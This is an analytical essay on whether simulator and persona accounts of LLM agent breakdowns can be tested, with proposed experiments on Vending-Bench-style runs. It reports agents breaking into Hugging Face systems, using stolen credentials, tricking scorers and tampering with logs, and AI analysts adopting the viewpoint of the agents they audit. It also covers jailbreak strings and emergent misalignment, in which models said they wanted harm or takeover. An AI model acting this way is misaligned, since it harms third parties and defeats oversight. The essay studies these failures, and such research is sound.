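The philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard of severe testing applies to the procedure as well as the theory. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw if the claim were false. Looking for a genre in a finished transcript fails this standard, because the reader would have found one whether or not the claim was true. The same claim could still pass a severe test if someone named the genre and its consequences before the run.

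### When a prediction fails

A theory can survive the failure of even a definite prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can test a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about the instruments. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, so a determined defender can always blame an assumption.

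Sometimes the defender is right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers blamed an unseen planet instead of Newton's theory of gravity, calculated where the planet should be, and found Neptune. They explained Mercury's unexpected motion the same way, but never found the planet they proposed. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who tried to improve on Popper, judged whole series of such repairs. He called a research programme progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of these turn up, and degenerating if its repairs only accommodate facts that others have found.

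At least one prediction of the simulator account has failed. In *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ChatGPT reviewed imaginary films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating honest characters, one would expect them to admit that they had never heard of the films. Instead, they gave their opinions. The post attributes this to how people write online. People who haven't seen a film rarely post to say so, and most of the answers a model learns from therefore come from people who have. ChatGPT also refused to invent details about a made-up website, then confidently compared it with another made-up website.

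Commenters quickly defended the simulator account. One suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock, the *Star Trek* character, in a world where the film exists. This is a sensible reading of the request, since a human writer asked for Spock's review of a book called *Warp Drives for Dummies* would also invent the contents. But the commenter conceded that "reframing is possible in essentially all cases", and recommended treating frames such as "simulator" as sources of ideas, to be unpacked whenever the analysis gets serious.

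If the interpreter may freely choose the world that the character lives in, the character's honesty no longer predicts anything it will say about that world. The same defence would protect any explanation of a vending run. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku accused an honest supplier of theft, and one could say that it was accurately playing a shopkeeper in a story where the supplier is a thief. No false belief could then count against the explanation. One could test the defence by telling ChatGPT that some films on a list are invented and checking whether Spock's answers change.

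The Waluigi conjecture was also revised. Its author first claimed that there are traps no conversation escapes, then weakened this to traps that are hard to escape, because of a mathematical objection rather than contrary data. But the revised claim rules out much less than the original and doesn't specify how hard escape is, so by Lakatos's standard the revision is not progress.

### The limited author

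Marks and colleagues are more open than most about what would count against the persona selection model. They say an AI assistant's behavior supports the model if it resembles the behavior of people or characters in the training text, and counts against it if it is extremely unlike that of any such persona. They add that it is often hard to tell which kind of behavior one is seeing, and then discuss several cases that seem to count against the model.

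The simplest apparent counterexamples to the persona selection model are mistakes that people rarely make. Language models that are good at advanced mathematics have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". To explain why such errors need not refute the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the last case would be evidence against the persona selection model, because the author is no longer trying to portray the character. Marks and colleagues think that typical strange errors fit one of the first two cases. In the strawberry example, the language model probably lacks the correct answer, so the Assistant it portrays lacks it too.

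One can test the claim that the model miscounts letters out of ignorance, even though it sounds like an excuse. If the model also miscounts letters in text that contains no assistant, it has a limitation that exists independently of the theory.

A stranger example involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user that the sum was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was correct. The model clearly knew the answer. Marks and colleagues guess that it was trying to combine a belief that the Assistant knows arithmetic with a conflicting belief that the Assistant answers "No" to very simple yes-or-no questions, perhaps because it suspects a trick. They compare this to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They may be right, but inconsistent directions could explain almost any contradiction, and there is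 no independent evidence yet that the model holds the second belief for that reason.

Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. It is hard to imagine a character who would find such a string persuasive. Marks and colleagues suggest that the string interferes with the model's portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk would change how their characters behave. They make this more than a label by adding that researchers search for strings that make the reply begin with agreement, and that a model portraying characters would naturally continue such a reply.

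A model asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually produce text that resembles its training documents. Marks and colleagues describe this as the Assistant persona breaking down and the model going back to generating plausible text in no particular character.

Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but together they leave very little behavior that would count against the account. If an agent behaves like a person, the explanation is the character, and if it behaves unlike any person, the explanation is that the model portrayed the character badly or stopped portraying it. In the o3-mini run, the model may have been playing a clerk stuck in a routine, may have had a fault in how it makes tool calls, or may have stopped portraying the Assistant and been continuing a repetitive text. Marks and colleagues say that their model predicts human-like intentions, while the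 language model's abilities limit how well it carries them out. A transcript rarely shows whether the intentions or the abilities were at fault.

They also warn that the evidence from inside the models may be biased. Post-trained models reuse many internal representations from pre-training, which supports the persona selection model. But researchers may find the reused representations easier to interpret than new ones, so evidence for the model may be easier to find than evidence against it.

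### One coin flip, three explanations

The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how the same problem can arise under controlled conditions. In one example, heads meant that the Assistant would calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, while tails meant that it would write a program to find the most effective way to poison a city's water supply. The text stopped just as a user was about to announce the result, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. It gave 88% to one outcome and 1% to the other.

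Marks and colleagues tested 50 versions of the prompt by pairing each of five tasks the model likes with each of five it dislikes, and swapping which task went with heads. Across these versions, too, the model favored the outcome that led to the task it liked.

They offer three explanations. The first, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, is that the language model has its own preferences, which have come to mirror the Assistant's. The narrative view is that the model has learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. The operating system view is that the model has no preferences, but the Assistant's traits leak into other text, including the user's lines.

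If all three views make the result equally likely, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over another. All three also came after the result, so none of them predicted the 88% figure. The result does count against the view that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor of text. Someone who held that view should have expected heads and tails to be about equally likely, as they were before post-training.

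A different text might separate the remaining views, such as a story in which a character chooses between two tasks that no AI will ever have to do. If the Assistant's traits appear in everything the model writes, the character should share the Assistant's tastes. We would have much less reason to expect this if the model only predicts good luck for the Assistant. So the narrative view can be tested against its rivals, but only if its defenders don't adjust it to fit whichever result occurs.

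### Frameworks and the hypotheses they produce

Defenders of the simulator account can reply that this standard is too strict. The account is a framework, a general way of thinking about language models, and one should judge a framework by the hypotheses people derive from it. A single observation can't refute "think of light as a wave", but the idea leads to definite predictions about where bright and dark bands will appear.

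In a discussion under Janus's essay, a critical reviewer asked what calling GPT a simulator predicts if it doesn't mean that the model contains something close to simulated human minds. Without that meaning, almost any system that feeds its output back into itself could count as a simulator. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero works through future positions one move at a time, but calling it a simulator doesn't help predict its next move.

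One defender answered that you can predict what a model will write by working out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far and asking what that process would write next. The defender admitted that this is not literally true. If a document lists a huge number and its prime factors, the person who wrote it may have known the factors from the start, but the model can't work them out. The critic objected that the method only describes what developers train the model to do. Another defender conceded that the simulator framing is no more accurate than thinking directly about the next token, but valued it as a shorthand that makes larger thoughts easier and helps with writing prompts.

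The recipe does make predictions, so the framework isn't empty. But its defender intended it for base models, which have had no post-training, and the vending agents ran on post-trained models. Anyone who applies the recipe to a breakdown also needs an account, such as the persona selection model, of what post-training changed.

The critic also listed failed predictions that people had drawn from the essay. Some had concluded, for instance, that a model could never outperform humans at certain tasks because it was only simulating human thought. Defenders answered that the essay doesn't imply this, and they have a good case, since Janus had explicitly rejected such a limit. Still, if readers can't agree on what a framework predicted, it is hard to count either its failures or its successes.

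The scaling hypothesis, a much more famous idea in AI, has a similar problem. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about larger models. The weak claim is that a model's error on new data falls along a curve called a power law as developers use more computing power to train it. This is easy to falsify, because the curve could flatten out. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can falsify the strong claim in its present form, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. They find the weak claim uninteresting by itself, since people care about the curve mainly for what it might imply about abilities.

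The simulator account similarly contains two claims. The first, that a base model's text will resemble its training text, is testable but does little to explain why a vending business collapses. The second, that the story has changed genre, would explain the collapse, but people who make this claim usually don't specify which genre it changed to, when, or with what effect. Evidence for the first claim should not be counted as evidence for the second.

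Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also warn that the way a change is measured can make it look sudden. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when researchers marked each answer right or wrong. The jump disappeared when the researchers measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Similarly, a reader who sorts an agent's messages into "business" and "crisis" could make a steady rise in tone look like a sudden change of genre.

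The persona selection model has a better claim to be a productive framework because it makes testable predictions about how models will behave after different kinds of training. Marks and colleagues also say that it didn't seem to become a weaker predictor during 2025, although developers expanded post-training substantially that year. But they describe this as an intuitive impression and don't give a count of successful and failed predictions. Successful predictions about personas also wouldn't settle the separate claim about genre.

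### Interpreters who complete the story

People who read transcripts also bring their own stories to them. Venkatesh Rao wrote about this in an August 2026 essay, in a section of his newsletter that he labels AI-assisted. The essay discusses a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and commentators disagreed about whether the incident was the beginning of a machine civilization or an ordinary security failure.

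Rao names the error he sees after Walter Mitty, the daydreamer in a 1939 story by James Thurber. Mitty drives past a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. The hospital is real, but the rest comes from the kind of story it reminds him of. Rao thinks interpreters do the same when a real similarity suggests a genre and they mistake the genre's details for evidence. His main example is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compared a single agent to Alexander the Great and described agents that ran out of context as dying. The agents did leave information for later agents, which is somewhat like an inheritance, but it doesn't follow that they had loyalty, ambition or a sense of time.

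Rao makes a second complaint about the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who saw the incident as confirming long-standing predictions about AI. The agents had wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. By Rao's account, Mowshowitz partly excused the mistake because a well-designed scorer would have made that check. Rao objects that both correct and incorrect beliefs then count as evidence of sophisticated reasoning. Popper made the same complaint about Adler, but here it rests on Rao's summary of Mowshowitz's argument.

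Even METR's investigation had this problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had too many messages to read, so it gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Rao, METR found that these agents would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent they were studying. If an agent describes its situation as a crisis, an AI analyst may report a crisis, and a human reader may take the report as independent confirmation.

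Rao does think that stories influenced the agents themselves. One agent had recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. Rao points out that nothing had changed except what the situation meant to the agent. But the agent may have believed a message that gave it permission, just as Haiku believed that its supplier had cheated it. A false belief is enough to explain the action without appealing to genre.

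Rao finds Mitty in the agents, in Patel, in Mowshowitz and in the investigation. He accuses the skeptics of a related error, named after an Isaac Asimov robot that runs a power station perfectly on the basis of an invented religion. Between them, the two stories can describe how everyone in the dispute behaves. To his credit, Rao asks for "discriminating counterfactuals", meaning experiments for which the competing interpretations predict different results. One of his proposals that applies directly to a vending agent is to change what the agent has written about its situation, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether it uses its tools differently.

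## What the account must state in advance

Rewriting what an agent has said and watching what it does next is a good test only if somebody has said beforehand what should happen. Defenders of the narrative explanation would have to commit themselves on six points:

1. A closed list of genres, with written rules for recognizing each one.
2. A sign of the change of genre that appears before the agent stops doing useful work.
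3. An effect of wording: the same facts in a flat or an alarmed tone should lead to different outcomes.
4. A link to the training text: genres that are common there should also be common in breakdowns.
5. A list of outcomes that the explanation forbids.
6. A named source of drift, since a model that samples exactly from its own mixture of genres doesn't drift on average.

Each point must be refutable by some observation. It is worth testing only if a mechanistic account, which explains breakdowns by measurable things such as errors or context length, predicts something different.

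### A closed list of genres

A list of story types for vending agents might contain the business log, the legal dispute, the emergency, the confession of despair and surreal fiction, plus "none of these". The rules for sorting excerpts into these types have to be concrete enough for a stranger to apply. For example, an excerpt might count as a legal dispute if at least two messages threaten a named party with legal consequences. The excerpt with Claude 3.5 Haiku's one-second deadline then counts as a legal dispute, even if it reads like a parody, because the threats don't have to be sensible.

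The coders who apply the rules shouldn't know how the run ended. A coder who knows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up writing to the FBI may read its first anxious email as the opening of a crime story. To prevent this, researchers could cut each run into excerpts of 50 messages, remove message numbers, dates and bank balances, and mix in excerpts from runs that made money.

The list fails if many excerpts from broken runs, say more than a fifth, fall under "none of these". Researchers may then add a genre, but they need new runs to test the longer list. The list also fails if its labels don't help predict which runs will break down. If a mechanistic account is right, knowing the genre shouldn't improve the prediction once you know how many errors an agent has met and how wrong its stock records are.

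### Getting coders to agree

Rules are useful only if two people who apply them get the same labels, and the raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two coders each call 20% of excerpts an emergency. If they chose at random, both would say "emergency" 4% of the time and both would say "not an emergency" 64% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of excerpts without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

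κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If these coders agreed on 85% of excerpts, their kappa would be (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.53.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on failed agent runs. Its benchmark, HORIZON, has seven categories of failure, including planning errors, false assumptions and "history error accumulation", where later steps build on an early mistake. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs and had a language model do most of the labeling. Before relying on the model, they had two experts label the same 40 failures, which gave a kappa of 0.61. They then compared the model with one human on 40 failures, which gave a kappa of 0.84.

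Genre researchers could use this procedure with more runs. If the labels were as unbalanced as in the example above, a kappa of 0.61 from 40 runs could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The 0.84 measures only the model's agreement with one expert, whose labeling habits the other may not have shared.

Some of HORIZON's categories are also hard to separate. In its examples, "catastrophic forgetting" means the agent ignores an instruction that is still in the context, while "memory limitation" means the information has dropped out. But the longer definition of forgetting includes limited context windows as a possible cause. A coder who sees an agent violate an earlier instruction could reasonably choose either label. This overlap is less serious because HORIZON allows several labels for one run. A genre study could do the same, as long as its predictions specify how to count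 a mixed excerpt.

Model judges can also adopt the viewpoint of the agent they are reading about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers about 1,300 of the Hugging Face transcripts, describes AI analysts doing this. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless description. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious, and a second AI analyst who reviewed the case suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning it was.

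As a precaution, a test of the narrative explanation can use one judge who sees only the tool calls and their results to decide when useful work stopped, and another who sees only the prose to label its genre. Researchers can also plant excerpts that describe a healthy business in alarmed terms and check whether the first judge's decisions change.

METR also found that its classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so it merged the two categories. That is sensible in an investigation, but researchers running a test should merge any categories using practice transcripts, before they label the test transcripts.

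### A sign that comes before the failure

If a change of genre causes a breakdown, the change has to come first. Researchers could date the change by the first excerpt that both coders label as something other than a business log. They could date the breakdown by the last useful tool call in the run's record, such as an order, a price change or a restocking.

The order of events isn't enough to establish a story-based explanation. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent sounded alarmed before it closed the business, which fits such an explanation. But its false belief about the delivery came even earlier, and anyone who wrongly believes that a business is failing will probably sound alarmed before giving up.

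A better comparison would take all the runs that are still trading at message 200 and have had the same number of errors, then check which fail in the next 200 messages. The narrative explanation predicts that runs showing the sign of alarm will fail more often. It is weakened if they don't, or if the alarm usually starts after the last useful action. A mechanistic account treats alarm as a symptom, so it predicts that the sign will add little information about which runs fail once researchers have allowed for errors and false beliefs. In practice they could never allow for every false belief, so even a clear difference would leave room for doubt.

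The sign might also be something inside the model. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely it is behaving like the usual helpful Assistant. Emotional conversations could move the model along this axis, and its behavior became less like the Assistant's. A shift that appeared before the agent wrote anything alarmed would be a better sign than tone, because it would not depend on a coder's reading of the agent's complaints. However, the axis measures a change of character, and testing the genre claim would require a similar measurement for kinds of document.

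### What the training text should predict

The relevant frequency is how often business records in the training text turn into each of the listed genres. Legal disputes, for example, may be common on the internet but not often follow a business log. For models with public training data, researchers could sample business records, count what they turn into, and write down a predicted ranking of breakdown styles before running any agents. If the observed ranking were unrelated to the predicted one, the commitment would fail.

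A successful ranking would prove less than it seems to, because a model that breaks down for any reason still has to write something, and its style will come from text it has learned. A mechanistic account is therefore compatible with training text affecting the style of breakdowns. The two explanations differ on how often breakdowns happen. If two models have the same design but one has learned from many more business records that end in crisis, the narrative explanation predicts that this model will break down more often, while a mechanistic account predicts that both will break down equally often but in different styles.

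The count must also include documents that don't tell stories. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026), which argues that models reproduce narrative patterns from their training data, acknowledges that instructional texts follow a logical structure rather than a plot such as the hero's journey. An agent's context is full of tool descriptions and error reports, so it may resemble a manual, which rarely ends in disaster, more than a novel.

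### Naming the source of drift

Several things could push a run toward crisis, and each makes a different prediction.

| Proposed source of drift | What researchers change | What should happen if the proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news from outside | Make deliveries punctual and remove error messages | Crises become rare |
| Forgetting | Let the model see more of its history | Crises become rarer |
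| Overreaction to alarming words | Let the model continue a calm log with no outside messages | Alarm grows faster than in human-written logs with the same beginning |
| Business records that often turn into crises | The same | Alarm grows about as fast as in the human-written logs |

Defenders have to choose an explanation from the table before the test. If they choose forgetting and a longer history doesn't help, they can't switch to bad news and count the same runs as support.

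Some choices distinguish the accounts better than others. Anyone would expect fewer breakdowns when deliveries are punctual. The forgetting explanation gives a sharper contrast, because it predicts that a longer history will help, while an account based on context length predicts that it will hurt. Only the last row depends on how stories develop.

### Outcomes the account must forbid

The narrative explanation could forbid, for example:

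- a run that coders label as an emergency for 200 messages while the agent trades as well as agents in calm runs
- an agent that returns to useful work while its text stays in the crisis genre
- a dramatic breakdown in which the text remains a business log until the last useful action

A mechanistic account has no reason to forbid any of these, since the tone of the text isn't what makes the agent fail.

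Gemini 2.0 Flash already seems to have broken the second prohibition, since it went back to selling while still narrating its despair. Defenders of the explanation could drop this prohibition, or count ironic fiction as a separate genre that allows an agent to work. Either change is legitimate, but the Gemini run couldn't count as support for the revised explanation, because they would have made the change to fit that run. Defenders also need to say whether the explanation covers breakdowns with a flat tone, such as o3-mini's 1,300 polite repetitions.

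Because coders make mistakes, the explanation should state a prohibition as a maximum rate instead of a flat ban. Suppose it says that at most 5% of runs in the emergency genre will go on trading normally. Then 60 such runs should produce at most three exceptions on average. If the true rate were 5%, seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so seven would be strong evidence against the explanation.

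### The same facts in a different tone

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict about wording. If the model's estimate of the genre affects what it does next, a report written in an alarmed tone should lead to more breakdowns than a flat report of the same facts. An account based on errors or context length predicts no difference, because both reports describe the same error at about the same length.

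*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest existing test. It uses three text games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers and a diamond theft in a mansion. In each game, the agent works through four stages, and its menu always offers the same kinds of action: reading a document, talking to someone, running a test or moving. Three models played the games with ten personas, such as a methodical reader or a sociable learner, in 1,890 sessions overall.

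The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The agents talked most in the outbreak, read most in the computer fault and tested most in the theft. Wang, Lester and Srivastava infer from this pattern that stereotypes in the training text are the cause, but they don't count anything in that text. They argue that the agents weren't just adapting sensibly, because the favored action often went with worse results. Talking more in the outbreak went with less success in two of the three models, though reading more in the computer fault went with more success.

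This is good evidence that a story can change what an agent does when its options stay the same, but weaker evidence about breakdowns. An agent may reasonably expect talking to be more useful in an outbreak than in a computer fault, even if this game doesn't reward it. Agents that are already failing may talk more, which would produce the same correlation. The software also cleared the context after every stage and kept only the agent's answer, so a crisis had little chance to build up.

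*StoryCoder* (2026) changes the genre directly, though not for agents, by having models rewrite programming problems as stories before solving them. When the models could choose the genre, Claude 3.5 Haiku favored one called "Mathematical Mystery" and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored fantasy adventures. Performance fell when the researchers imposed administrative, legal or memorial genres, but this may just be because those genres are bad ways to explain a programming problem.

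Studies that change only the emotional tone have found smaller effects. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) put emotional sentences in front of reasoning and knowledge questions, which usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and stronger emotion added little. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025), GPT-4 tended to answer negative prompts in an upbeat way, and the effects of tone disappeared on sensitive topics. An alarmed message could therefore make an agent calmer, so the prediction has to specify the direction of the effect.

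*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) is closer to the vending machine case. Emotional states changed how agents planned and how often they succeeded, but had the least effect on the component that carries out tool calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku's run fits this pattern because the model called its tools correctly while pursuing an absurd legal claim.

Changing only the tone of a message is hard. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents with impossible tasks, a different prompt made one agent more likely to stop directly instead of first asking a human for help. But the new prompt also told the agent to stop if the tests were flawed, so it may have been following instructions. Error messages often contain instructions too. Of the 3,001 error messages examined in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026), drawn from 150 widely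 used servers that connect agents to tools, 949 included a next step. If the alarmed version of a message adds "contact support immediately", the experiment tests whether the agent follows instructions, not how it responds to tone.

The position of a message also matters. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave 13 open models the same advice about failed tool calls, either inside the tool's result or in a user message, and either kept or removed the record of the failed call. These changes alone affected what the models did next. For example, Llama models handled the decision to stop very badly when the record was removed, but putting the advice in a new user message and keeping the record avoided the problem.

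An experiment on tone must therefore put both versions in the same place. The result also shows that the form of a message can affect an agent for reasons that may be unrelated to stories. A defender of the story-based explanation could count a new user message as a change of genre only if the closed list already included it.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) handles another difficulty by comparing pairs of runs that differ in the user's manner and excluding failures in which the user withheld necessary information. It still counts avoidable errors, such as accepting a user's vague description of a device when a diagnostic tool was available. None of these studies varied the tone of events in a long business simulation and then counted breakdowns, and it seems nobody else has published such an experiment.

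### A two-by-two experiment

The missing experiment could use a simulation like *Vending-Bench*. Researchers would start every run from the same saved record of a business that has traded normally for a few weeks and has an order due today, then vary two things.

The first is a delivery error. In half the runs, the goods arrive before the agent tries to stock the machine. In the other half, they arrive in the afternoon, so an attempt to stock in the morning fails. This situation set off most of the original breakdowns.

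The second is the tone of the simulation's automatic messages. A flat message might read, "Stocking failed. Item not in storage. Delivery due today by 18:00." The alarmed version might read, "ALERT! STOCKING FAILED! Item NOT in storage! Delivery due TODAY by 18:00!" Both give the same facts in the same order and at the same point in the record, and neither contains instructions for the agent. Where there is no delivery error, the daily fee notice and the stock report are written in the same two tones.

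Defenders of the narrative explanation should supply perhaps ten versions of the messages in each tone before the experiment, because one pair of wordings isn't enough. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on a voting task, cautions that its results depend on the particular phrases it used. Supplying the versions in advance would also prevent defenders from objecting afterwards that the alarmed messages weren't alarming enough.

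The researchers also need to check that the change in tone didn't alter what agents believe about the facts. They can copy a run just after the message, ask the copy where the goods are and when they are due, and then discard it so that the questions don't affect the run. If agents that read the alarmed version more often say that the supplier has cheated them, the tone has changed a belief. That false belief could explain a later breakdown even if genre had no effect.

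A run counts as a breakdown if the agent sells nothing for 30 simulated days in a row. A program can check this, so the main result doesn't depend on human coders. The percentages below are invented, but each account would have to supply similar ones.

| Account | Flat, no error | Alarmed, no error | Flat, delivery error | Alarmed, delivery error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of genre | 5% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
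| Accumulated errors or loss of track of the environment | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Context length | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The accounts differ most in the last two columns of the table. If the breakdown rate doubles when only the tone changes, the two mechanistic accounts are incomplete. If the rate stays at 20%, the genre claim has failed in the case where it should have been easiest to confirm.

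A doubled rate still wouldn't prove the genre claim, because a human-like persona might also panic more when its messages are full of capital letters. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check whether the agent has also become suspicious of an unrelated supplier.

### How many runs it takes

The usual standards are a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that an experiment reports a difference only 5% of the time when there isn't one. The second means that it detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of runs needed in each group is approximately:

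n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 79

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the two breakdown rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the squared difference between them. So it takes about 80 runs per group to tell a 20% breakdown rate from a 40% one, or 320 for all four groups.

With only five runs in each group, as in *Vending-Bench*, a standard exact test would detect the difference only about 3% of the time. The group with the lower true breakdown rate would have at least as many breakdowns as the other group more than a third of the time.

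Even with 80 runs per group, the test would detect the predicted rise from 5% to 15% in runs without a delivery error only a little more than half the time. A reliable test would need about 140 runs per group. If the flat and alarmed groups each had 80 runs and broke down in exactly 20% of them, the result would rule out a difference of more than about 12 percentage points, but not a smaller one. Ruling out a difference of more than 5 points would take about 490 runs per group.

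At roughly 25 million tokens per run, 320 runs of the original simulation would use 8 billion tokens. Researchers could reduce this by stopping each run after two or three simulated months. The choice of model is a bigger problem. If a recent model breaks down in 1% of flat runs and 2% of alarmed ones, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 runs per group. The experiment is therefore practical mainly with older or smaller models that still break down often, and its result might not apply to the best current models.

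Woo and colleagues fixed the plans of two studies before collecting data, put part of one plan in a public registry and archived their raw outputs. A narrative explanation would be much harder to adjust afterwards if a table of its predictions were registered in advance.

### Replacing the agent's narration

The two-by-two experiment changes what the agent reads from outside. Rao's proposed test changes the agent's own words. The simplest version replaces them with "working on it". If the agent's tool use stays the same, its narration had no effect on its actions. If its actions change, the narration helped produce them, much as a mathematician's notes affect the next line of a proof.

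Deleting an agent's narration removes its plans, calculations and beliefs along with its tone. If Sonnet stops writing to the FBI after researchers delete its narration, it may have stopped because it no longer has a record of believing that the business had closed. A better design varies tone and belief separately.

| Narration in the saved record | Genre claim predicts | Account based on false beliefs predicts |
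|---|---|---|
| Alarmed, with the false belief (the original) | Breakdown continues | Breakdown continues |
| Flat, with the same false belief | Agent often returns to work | Breakdown continues |
| Alarmed, with the belief corrected | Breakdown often continues | Agent returns to work |
| "Working on it" | Agent often returns to work | Agent returns to work if it checks its stock |

For Sonnet's run, the flat version might read, "There have been no sales for ten days, so the business has failed and I am closing it." This keeps the mistake but removes the sense of emergency. The corrected version could be as frantic as the original but state that the goods have arrived and that the business would end only after ten days of unpaid fees.

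The researchers would have to edit everything the agent can reread, including its scratchpad and stored notes, or the old tone would return the first time it looked something up. Sent emails are harder to handle because suppliers may already have answered them, and if researchers rewrite a threat, a worried reply to it no longer makes sense. The cleanest point to intervene is after the agent's prose has become alarmed but before it has sent any alarmed email.

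Eighty restarts from one saved run would also show only what could have happened in that run, so a general conclusion needs many different runs, with a few restarts of each version. An effect of narration would not show that the narration was accurate, because, as Rao points out, a false description can still guide behavior. An agent whose actions depend on the sentence "this is a federal crime" may be responding to the belief, the tone or both. The two middle rows of the table are meant to distinguish these possibilities.

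## What experiments on personas have tested

Nobody seems to have run those restarts. Researchers have instead tested whether a language model contains something like characters, and whether a change of character changes what the model does. The whole simulator account assumes both. Experiments could have shown this assumption to be false but mostly haven't, although few of them involved an agent and almost none involved a long run.

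### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, but in reply to unrelated questions it also said it wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice "emergent misalignment".

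The simulator account explains the broad misbehavior by saying that training raises the probability of every character who would have given the answers in the dataset. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and malicious people do other bad things too. If so, training on the same code should cause less misbehavior when the request gives an innocent reason for it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad misbehavior didn't appear when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. If the framing had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the simulator account. However, Marks and colleagues published their version of the explanation after these results were known, so it fits them but didn't predict them.

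Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect beyond code. They generated wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

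Researchers also trained versions of o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers, so it had no malicious author's text to copy. The original o3-mini often writes in its reasoning that it is answering as ChatGPT. After this training, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or another alter ego instead.

A rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. Wang and colleagues used bad advice to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to erode, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. In the reinforcement learning experiments, though, versions without safety training became much more misaligned than those with it, so safety training seems to matter there.

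The framing result also has a complication. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained on insecure code under the instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Because the instruction explains the bad code, the training should give no evidence about the model's usual character, and the model did behave well under ordinary prompts. Telling it "You are evil" brought the misbehavior back, which fits the simulator account. But telling it "You write secure code" also brought some of it back, and that prompt hardly suggests an evil character. The model seems instead to have linked the misbehavior to prompts like the ones in its training, which it could do without simulating any character.

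### A villain among two million features

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning to find out what had changed inside the model. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token on the way to a prediction. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. Researchers can also add a feature's pattern to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering.

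From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text and to prompts that use role-play to try to get around a model's rules. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misbehavior.

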